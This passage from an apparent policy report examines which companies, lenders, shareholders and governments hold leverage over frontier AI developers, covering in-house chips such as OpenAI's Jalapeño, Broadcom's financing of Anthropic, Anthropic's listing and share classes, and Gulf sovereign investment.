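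The formal designation in March was narrower and concerned Claude's use in military work. Within days, all three companies said they would keep offering Claude to their customers for everything else. They also kept supplying Anthropic. Amazon signed its $110 billion contract in April, Google continued amending its own until October, and Microsoft's contract was due to start in November.

The three companies did only what the formal order required, even though the customer asking for more was the US military. They also had a lot of money at stake in Anthropic. They therefore seem unlikely to cut Anthropic off over a voluntary safety standard, when nobody as important would be pressing them to. Their response is better evidence for the version of the proposal in which cloud providers enforce a government's rules, since they did stop offering Claude for military work. However, the designation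 never legally required them to stop supplying compute, so it did not test whether they would obey an order to do that.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed both cases in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

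## In-house chips at Google, OpenAI and SpaceX

Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of chip, all designed by other companies. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are trying to depend less on chip sellers by designing their own accelerators, known as in-house chips. Google has been doing this for about ten years. OpenAI unveiled its first chip in June 2026, and SpaceX and Tesla are building a factory so they can manufacture chips as well as design them.

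Nvidia is the chip seller that Google, OpenAI and SpaceX most want to depend on less. Its chips provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. But producing an accelerator also takes other companies, some of which have fewer competitors than Nvidia does.

### How an accelerator gets made

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is a well-documented example. The first step in designing a chip is the architecture, when engineers decide which calculations it should do fastest and how data should move around it. According to OpenAI (2026), the company did this itself, starting from what it knew about running its own models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes how the engineers divided the chip into 64 slices and paired each with its own slice of memory to shorten the distance data travels.

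Engineers then describe the circuits in code and turn that code into a physical layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. OpenAI relied on Broadcom for much of this work. Broadcom also owns ready-made designs for some of the parts of an AI chip that are hardest to design, such as the circuits that send data between chips at very high speed. The finished layout is then sent to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

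TSMC manufactures Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Each chip has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, probably from Samsung, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). TSMC's CoWoS packaging process joins the memory to the processor.

Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, builds the chips into boards and racks. Each rack holds 128 Jalapeños and stands beside a rack of ordinary AMD processors that control them. Broadcom's network switches can link 16 Jalapeño racks, or 2,048 chips, into one system.

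The last step is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out each part of a model's calculations on the chip. OpenAI does this itself, with a lot of help from its coding tool, Codex. It therefore does the first and last steps and buys most of what comes between them.

### Who could refuse Google?

Google designs its TPUs with outside partners, trains its Gemini models on them and runs them in its own data centers. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google can also pay for the chips itself. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that four of the company's six custom accelerator customers could fund their own purchases. The exceptions were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

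Most of the threats in the earlier cases would therefore not work on Google. No cloud company can close its account, and a lender that refused it would mostly lose a good customer. If Nvidia stopped selling it GPUs, Google would lose revenue from renting them to cloud customers, but Gemini would keep running.

Broadcom could do Google more damage because it develops most of Google's TPUs. Under a long-term agreement the two companies signed recently, Broadcom plans to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year. Google has also brought in the Taiwanese designer MediaTek for one version of its newest generation. In *Broadcom*, Morningstar says it had expected Google to add a second designer, but it expects Broadcom to keep most of the volume for at least five years.

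MediaTek gives Google an alternative to Broadcom, although perhaps not an immediate one. Tan said that Broadcom was already shipping its version of the new TPU while MediaTek, which had started earlier, was not. He has an interest in making his rival look slow, but if he is right about the dates, Google could not move all its TPU work to MediaTek without a delay.

Google would have even more trouble replacing TSMC or the memory makers. It also needs electricity and building permits, like any other data center owner.

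A refusal by any of the chip companies would take effect slowly, because Google could keep using the TPUs it already has but couldn't add more. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years. If every developer's computing power also doubled each year, a company that started level with its rivals and got no new chips for a year would end up with half their computing power. That would be a disaster for a frontier developer, but Google could keep serving its customers and would have months to negotiate or redesign its chips.

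Google designs its own chips but still has fewer than it wants. An analyst on Broadcom's call noted that Google still says it is short of supply, which helps explain why it rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Losing SpaceX's chips would be much less serious for Google than for Anthropic.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. That count starts when engineers began writing the circuit code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. They also describe that period, about 16 months, as extremely fast.

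A developer that wants to stop buying from Nvidia would wait about three and a half years for large numbers of its own chips if it started from nothing and matched OpenAI's pace. Neither of the earlier figures covers that whole wait, because after tape-out TSMC had to make samples, OpenAI had to test them, and the suppliers had to prepare for mass production. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end.

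The chip program might also fail. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on in-house AI chips for much longer without success. However, Broadcom now expects to start production shipments of a Meta chip by about the end of October 2026.

### How Jalapeño performs

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on August 25, 2026, at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. It used InferenceX, a public test of how efficiently a system answers requests, and ran three models with downloadable weights. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems when both generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

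| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt | Shortest time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's | 1.03 seconds, against 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 seconds, against 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 seconds, against 5.31 |

Work per watt matters because OpenAI can get money and floor space more easily than electricity. Nvidia's GB300 still does 20% to 25% more work per chip than OpenAI's Jalapeño, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, but it has twice the rated power.

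Nvidia's systems perform better when a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large model to check. ServeTheHome reported that Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 shrank to about 1.5 times in work per watt and 2.2 times in response time when only the GB300 used this method. OpenAI expects the method to speed up Jalapeño too.

Blackwell is also the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño, because Nvidia's customers will be using its newer Vera Rubin systems by the time OpenAI has many Jalapeños. OpenAI left Vera Rubin out of its published tests, but Shan and colleagues made the comparison using results that Nvidia and CoreWeave had released in July. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same output per dollar. They also watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab. Their main reservation is that the test uses single requests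 of a fixed length, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step tasks of AI agents.

Jalapeño seems good enough to replace Nvidia's chips for serving customers. Tan says a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU. He sells custom chips and may be overstating the saving, but even a smaller one would let OpenAI bargain harder with Nvidia over the GPUs it still buys.

### Training still needs Nvidia

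OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train models. The chip reaches its top speed with a compact number format that may not be precise enough for training, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely for training and serving. It currently uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

I think Jalapeño reduces Nvidia's leverage over training as well as serving, because the two compete for the same machines. This matters for safety proposals, which are mostly meant to influence training.

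As OpenAI moves customer requests to Jalapeño, its in-house chip, it frees Nvidia chips for training. If Nvidia refused to sell OpenAI any more, OpenAI could serve its customers on Jalapeños and train on the Nvidia chips it was already using, since Nvidia cannot take back chips it has sold.

Training and inference also overlap. Much of modern training consists of running a model on practice problems and rewarding its good answers, and Jalapeño could in principle run the model. Nvidia's threat would still harm OpenAI, since OpenAI's next models would need more training compute than its last ones, but the harm would take longer to appear.

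### What OpenAI has received so far

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators (OpenAI, 2025). The first racks are due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. At the time of the announcement, the companies had signed a term sheet for the racks, which outlines a deal and is usually not binding.

Very little of the 10 GW exists yet. Broadcom told investors in September that it had begun shipping Jalapeño, but according to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had only engineering samples in late August. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that OpenAI expected to install a limited number of systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027.

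Tan expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027 and more than 5 GW in 2028, including a second-generation chip that was close to tape-out in September. That would leave less than 4 GW for 2029. A pair of Jalapeño racks draws about 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 GW could power up to about a million chips. Tan warned that chips can arrive before the buildings are ready.

OpenAI will not necessarily own the Jalapeño chips it designed. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of them, and OpenAI plans to put the chips in data centers owned by Microsoft and other partners. Microsoft could cut off OpenAI's access to the chips in its data centers, just as it could with Nvidia chips there. OpenAI also needs help paying for the chips, and Broadcom is helping to arrange the loans.

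### Terafab

SpaceX wants to go further than Google or OpenAI by manufacturing its own chips. Elon Musk announced the project, Terafab, in March 2026 (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). SpaceX and Tesla are building the factory in Grimes County, Texas. According to Hong (2026, *Everything's bigger in Texas*), it would cover 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building, and the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion.

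Terafab would make processors and memory and package them together under one roof. Google and OpenAI have the fewest alternatives at these stages, so Terafab is the only one of the three projects that tries to remove the worst chokepoints. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* argues that designers could also test changes sooner if they did not have to coordinate with several other companies.

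Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run an advanced chip factory, so they have turned to Intel, which has. Intel joined their Terafab project and offered its ability to design, manufacture and package chips, according to Engadget's *Intel gets on board with Musk's Terafab project*. Peddie reports in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* that Terafab is licensing Intel's newest manufacturing process. SpaceX would therefore need Intel instead of TSMC for these chips, at least until its own engineers could develop the next process without help. It would presumably also need ASML's machines, since no other company makes them.

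Peddie expects a research factory to make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in late 2026 or early 2027. In October, Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, but said "we don't know if we will actually achieve this or not". Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) also quotes him calling the schedule "very aggressive".

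Terafab's eventual goal is to produce enough chips each year to use 1 terawatt (1,000 GW) of power. Broadcom's six customers, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, want about 30 GW of its chips over two years. Terafab's goal is more than 60 times that yearly rate, but its $16.8 billion first phase is only about a third more than SpaceX's AI segment invested in 2025. The goal is therefore almost no help in predicting what the factory will produce in 2028.

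Even if Terafab opens on time, its chips may not replace the Nvidia chips that train Grok. Peddie reports that Terafab will divide its output between chips for robots and radiation-hardened chips for use in space. SpaceX will probably keep buying from Nvidia for its data centers in Memphis and Southaven until at least late 2028.

The project also depends on local government. Its backers have filed eight applications for tax breaks with two school districts, and warned that without them the project would probably move to another state. Nearly 900 county residents have signed a petition against it. But the politics have favored Musk so far, since Texas has given SpaceX a $30 million grant for the factory.

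### Does the dependence move or just become visible?

People often argue that in-house chips free a developer from Nvidia but leave it dependent on fewer and less visible companies. To help check this, the table shows who does each step. Terafab does not exist yet, so its column describes the plan.

| Step | Nvidia GPU | OpenAI's Jalapeño | Terafab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | OpenAI and Broadcom | SpaceX and Tesla |
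| Manufacture | TSMC | TSMC | Terafab, using Intel's process |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Probably Samsung | Terafab |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC | Terafab |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | ASML | Presumably ASML |

With Jalapeño, OpenAI replaced Nvidia with Broadcom as the company between it and two sets of suppliers, TSMC and the memory makers. OpenAI depends on those suppliers no less than before, because Nvidia needs them too.

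Broadcom has less reason than Nvidia to refuse an order from OpenAI. Nvidia sells the same chips to everyone, so in a shortage it can sell them to another customer instead. Broadcom would find it hard to sell finished Jalapeño chips to anyone but OpenAI. An analyst on the September call calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion for each gigawatt. At that rate, refusing to supply OpenAI's 5 GW in 2028 would also lose Broadcom $55 billion to $60 billion, about a quarter of the $230 billion it expects from AI chips that year.

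Broadcom has more leverage over OpenAI before production starts. It has reserved manufacturing capacity and memory for 2027 and 2028, and could give OpenAI's share to Google or Anthropic, both of which want more. OpenAI would then have to find another designer, replace the parts of the chip that Broadcom owns, and join the queue at TSMC.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all now depend on Broadcom. Broadcom expects to deliver 5 GW of TPUs for Anthropic in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028, far more than the 3.5 GW by 2031 that InterCapital reported. All three developers can still use Nvidia's chips for some of their work, so Broadcom is not a chokepoint by itself, though Broadcom and Nvidia together come much closer to being one.

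TSMC supplies both of them. It held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include older and simpler chips, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Tan said that memory, advanced wafers and the substrates that chips sit on limit what Broadcom can ship.

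An in-house chip leaves a developer more exposed to TSMC in one respect. When OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, TSMC cannot tell which ones OpenAI will use. OpenAI's Jalapeño chips are all for its own models, so TSMC could stop making them without affecting anyone else's chips.

### Intel and Samsung as alternatives

TSMC's position could weaken if its rivals catch up. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter. A developer that TSMC refused could at least ask Intel or Samsung.

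But both of those chips were the manufacturers' own products, a laptop processor and a phone processor, and making huge numbers of large accelerators for someone else is harder. Counterpoint Research reported that Samsung was still trying to raise its 2-nanometer yield, the fraction of chips that work. Samsung had only 7% of the foundry market in the second quarter, according to Design & Reuse's *Q2 Foundry Market Grows 29%* (2026). Advanced capacity is short across the industry, so neither company is likely to have a large idle factory.

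Moving a chip to another foundry also means redoing much of the physical design, because each foundry's process has its own rules. Intel and Samsung could therefore do little for a developer that TSMC cut off suddenly. Over several years, they could shorten the time a developer would need to replace TSMC, especially if it placed orders with them before any dispute.

### Faster chip design with AI

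AI could make that redesign much quicker. OpenAI's models helped engineers try out and check versions of Jalapeño, and the team could make major changes until the day it froze the circuit code. The models also found a layout for the chip's main calculating unit that took up 10% less space.

Better design tools do less to speed up the steps after design. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and will take about two more years to reach large-scale production. If AI had halved the time to tape-out, OpenAI would have saved eight months out of roughly 41. Later generations should go faster because OpenAI already has a team, racks and software, but making the chips at TSMC and building the data centers will still take time.

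AI has probably made a bigger difference to software. Developers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's chips, and having to rewrite it is one of the main obstacles to switching away from them. OpenAI used Codex to get three models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although it had not planned to run them on that chip. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts.

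If other developers can do the same, software would soon stop tying them to Nvidia, and they could use whichever accelerators they can get. Nvidia would lose leverage over them, but any safety-minded critics at TSMC or Samsung would not gain it. Manufacturing capacity would become a larger part of what a developer cannot replace, because AI has not yet made it much faster to build.

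## Loans from chip sellers, private credit and stock listings

Broadcom, which helps Google and OpenAI design their chips, has become a major source of credit for Anthropic. Nvidia plays a similar role for OpenAI. Chip sellers, private-credit firms and stock-market investors have put huge sums into frontier developers but received very little say in how the developers are run. Lenders have no vote, and the founders of the listed companies can outvote everyone else. Funders lose most of their power once they hand over the money, but they regain some of it if the developer breaks the terms or needs more money.

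### Broadcom's notes

Since March 31, 2026, Anthropic has had the right to pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of rent with notes, which are written promises to repay a debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes can cover only the quarterly fees on chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Anthropic can never draw the money as cash, so it can't use this credit to pay staff or rent chips from another company.

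According to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, the lease commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could pay for about a third of it. If the rent were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $6.3 billion a quarter and could pay entirely in notes for about 20 months.

Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, so Anthropic then owes interest on the interest. The rate is 9% a year on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period", presumably a time when Anthropic has broken certain terms. The debt after a number of quarters is

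original amount × (1 + yearly rate ÷ 4)^(number of quarters)

At 9% the debt grows by 2.25% a quarter, and at 13% by 3.25%. The table shows what happens to $1 billion.

| Time since Anthropic issued the note | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| 2 years | $1.195 billion | $1.292 billion |
| 3 years | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |

The higher rate adds about $162 million over three years to the amount owed on each $1 billion of notes. If Anthropic paid a full quarter's rent with notes during a breach period, it would owe about $1 billion more after three years than at the normal rate.

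A penalty like this is more credible than a threat to cut off supply, because a cloud company that refuses to serve Anthropic loses revenue, while a lender that charges a higher rate earns more as long as the borrower can pay. A lender that cared about safety could similarly write a loan in which failing an outside safety test starts a breach period. The lender would not have to shut anything down, and the developer would know the penalty in advance.

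The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't calculate how large a stake Broadcom might get. It would probably be small, because $42 billion is 2.4% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, which the Associated Press put at roughly $1.75 trillion in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Broadcom would also stop being a creditor for any debt it converted.

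### What happens if Anthropic defaults

The known terms give Broadcom power over Anthropic in these situations:

| Event | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A breach period | New notes cost 13% a year instead of 9% |
| Certain payment or performance defaults | Much of the remaining rent can fall due at once, and Anthropic may be unable to pay it with notes |
| Certain other circumstances | Anthropic may have to add cash to a restricted account that it opened for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 |

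A default is by far the most dangerous of these for Anthropic, because it could owe a very large sum just as it lost the credit it would have used to pay. If half of the $125.2 billion fell due, Anthropic would owe $62.6 billion, nearly half of the cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September. It could pay that, especially after its stock listing, but it would have much less left for its other suppliers.

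"Performance" here most likely means meeting the lease's requirements, not how well or safely Claude performs. Under the publicly known terms, Broadcom would gain no power over Anthropic if the company released a model that alarmed safety researchers.

Broadcom also has reasons not to press Anthropic too hard. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year, and Anthropic is likely to be its largest compute customer in 2027. But according to KSL, Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as hardware supplier and funder create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom may also bring in a financing partner, so Anthropic could end up owing some of the money to a lender that doesn't depend on it as a customer.

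Much of this power was still theoretical in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before it completed its listing in November.

### A company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic

Anthropic has also obtained chips through companies set up to borrow on its behalf. On June 9, 2026, Broadcom launched a financing program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. It started with $35 billion for more than 1 GW of computing capacity, which Anthropic would use at Fluidstack's sites from mid-year. The partners hope to supply more than 20 GW to developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028, according to Apollo (2026).

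A separate company borrows money to buy the TPUs, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. The lenders get no vote at Anthropic.

The June announcement didn't explain what Broadcom was contributing beyond its chips. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* reported that Broadcom was providing a key financial backstop, and called this a risky way to sell more chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* said the leasing company had about $35 billion of debt and that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of it.

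Broadcom's guarantee covers about 83% of the debt, so if Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would have only about $6 billion at risk. That gives them little reason to investigate how Anthropic tests its models. Broadcom has a much stronger reason, since it could lose $29 billion, but it took on the risk to sell chips, and making Anthropic slow down would hurt those sales.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom wanted to borrow up to $100 billion more for Anthropic and other companies. Of this, $60 billion to $70 billion would be senior debt, which a bankrupt borrower must repay before its other debts (SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026)). On October 26, Broadcom and its lenders announced a $63 billion deal for Anthropic alone. Another new company will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with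 deliveries starting in 2027. The August figure included other customers, so the smaller October total doesn't prove that lenders turned Broadcom down.

According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which give lenders the first claim on the new company's assets if it can't pay. Blackstone is the only firm committed to the second-lien loans, which have the next claim. Broadcom is also providing "residual value support" equal to the first-lien portion. Such support is generally a promise to make up the difference if the chips are worth less than expected.

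Blackstone was therefore probably the lender best placed to ask for a safety condition. It had less protection than the banks and more to lose if an accident or a court order damaged Anthropic's business. It was also the only committed second-lien lender, so Anthropic and Broadcom would have had to replace it if it had refused to lend. The announcement mentions no safety condition.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

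In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan for the campus in Ohio that SB Energy plans to build for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal and CNBC, reported that the loan would cover OpenAI's lease and some of the construction. It would not cover the chips, which could take the total cost above $500 billion. Nvidia was also considering whether to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases.

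OpenAI signed the Ohio lease in August, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the project. Nvidia's commitment could be much smaller than the one in the July reports, or still the full $250 billion, since the chips may account for more than half of the project's cost. The August deal is not evidence that Nvidia agreed to the $350 billion of chip financing.

A guarantee from Nvidia lets lenders who balked at OpenAI's credit rely on Nvidia's instead, but it leaves OpenAI dependent on Nvidia's goodwill. This is awkward for OpenAI, which designed Jalapeño partly to buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could have demanded almost any reasonable terms before it signed. The most obvious thing for it to want was a customer for its chips, which it will get.

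Nvidia and Broadcom now judge whether borrowers are sound enough to lend to, a job banks normally do. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom had to follow. If he is right, a chip seller that attached safety conditions to its guarantees would risk losing sales to one that didn't.

### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

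A developer that sells shares doesn't have to repay the money, but the buyers normally get votes. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Its founders kept control by dividing the shares into classes (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

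| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

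The trust chooses some directors, and shareholders elect the rest in a general vote, which the founders always win if they vote together. Even if the public bought every Class A share, it couldn't elect a single director without the founders' agreement.

Anthropic's largest business partners have even less formal power. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 in notes that are now converting into non-voting Class N shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has permanent authority to vote the shares of two charities, and employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, as Rijo reported.

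These rules protect Anthropic's safety commitments from investors. If a group of shareholders wanted Anthropic to skip a safety review that was delaying a profitable model, they could complain and sell their shares, but they couldn't replace the board. A pension fund that wanted Anthropic to accept stricter outside testing would also lose the vote, even if every other public shareholder agreed with it. The structure leaves safety to the founders and the trustees, which is reassuring only if they are more careful than the investors would be.

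The trustees do have some independence. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic created it because the directors of a public benefit corporation may put public interests ahead of profit but don't answer directly to the public. The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, according to an article by the reporter Cory Weinberg. They would therefore lose no money if a cautious decision lowered the share price.

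But AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or end the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a Harvard law paper that also found that a supermajority of investors could end the trust, although the paper preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's.

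Both accounts came before the prospectus, and the listing may have changed the rule. If the rule survived and the founders' Class F votes count toward the supermajority, outside investors have at most 49.9% of the votes and can't end the trust without the founders. If Class F votes don't count, investors may be able to end it on their own, and the trust would be least secure when it made an expensive decision for safety. The founders could also side with the investors, leaving the trust opposed by both the people who run the company and those who finance it. In 2023, OpenAI's old board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but had to take him back within a week.

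### SpaceX's simpler arrangement

SpaceX adopted two classes of shares before its listing in June 2026 and gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes, according to Weinberg. These give him about 82% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar arrangement at Meta, where he holds more than half the votes with less than 15% of the shares.

An Anthropic shareholder who wants more safety testing can try to persuade either the founders or the trustees, while a SpaceX shareholder has to persuade Musk, who can presumably choose the whole board. SpaceX's structure also gives investors no way to protect a safety commitment if he changes his mind.

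Listing made both companies disclose more. Anthropic filed 33 contracts and other documents with its prospectus, including the terms of the Broadcom notes, which had been private for almost seven months. Investors, journalists and regulators can now see who has lent Anthropic money and on what terms, except for the parts it blacked out. This helps anyone trying to organize its funders, though a vote would help more.

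Anthropic may need to sell more shares, and public shareholders can also refuse to buy them. The offering and the cash Anthropic held in September add up to a little over $210 billion, but it expects $451.6 billion of its computing and other commitments to come due before the end of 2030. Revenue may cover the difference. If it doesn't, Anthropic will have to return to investors or lenders, who could set conditions on the money.

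### Tighter credit in late 2026

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

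The Broadcom deals are circular because Broadcom helps finance purchases of its own chips. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom could lose its largest compute customer, the rent and the money it had guaranteed, all at once. "It feels that there's quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies," Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters.

The Bank's warning described a risk and doesn't mean that lenders had stopped lending. The clearest sign of tighter credit is its price. Oracle had to offer as much as 8.65% on notes it issued in November, and Anthropic's smaller suppliers still had to find financing for data centers they had promised to build. Yet the $63 billion leasing deal went ahead in October, and Anthropic sold its shares in November. Lenders seem to have become choosier, but a developer can still borrow enormous amounts if a company as strong as Broadcom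 or Nvidia backs it.

No lender is publicly known to have made a loan to a frontier developer conditional on AI safety. The redacted parts of Anthropic's contracts could contain such a condition, but that seems unlikely. A company may redact contract terms only if it considers them both immaterial and confidential, and it would be hard to call a safety clause immaterial if it could make billions of dollars due.

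Tighter credit could make lenders more interested in safety. If Broadcom and Nvidia became unwilling to guarantee more debt, a bank would have to judge for itself whether a developer could keep paying rent for five or twenty years. It would need to consider whether an accident, a lawsuit or a government order might stop the developer from selling its models, particularly now that insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. The bank might then ask for outside testing to help it assess those risks before lending.

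The developer could respond by looking for a less demanding lender, such as a state-owned fund in the Gulf. The bank would also care only about harm that the developer might have to pay for. Some of the disasters that worry AI safety researchers would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for them, and a lender has no financial reason to ask about those until they threaten its repayment.

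## Gulf sovereign wealth and data centers in the Gulf

A developer that dislikes a bank's conditions can instead seek funding from a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money. Since 2024, investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is due to help run a large data center in Abu Dhabi.

A Gulf state that invests in a developer can decline to invest again, while one that hosts the developer's data center can shut it down. Nvidia also needs the US government's approval to ship chips to the Gulf, which gives the government a veto over data centers there that it doesn't have over those in Texas.

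### Who owns what

Abu Dhabi's MGX owns stakes in all three developers. The emirate began planning it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). He is also the president's brother and controls G42.

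The table combines reports from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026), and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. QIA is the Qatar Investment Authority, and Humain is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund.

| Investor | Developer | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
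| MGX | Anthropic | Already had a stake when it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026; joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more at the November listing |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in early 2026 |
| QIA | Anthropic | Joined rounds of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May |
| QIA | xAI | Joined a round in December 2024 |
| Humain | xAI | Put $3 billion into the $20 billion round; its stake later became SpaceX shares |

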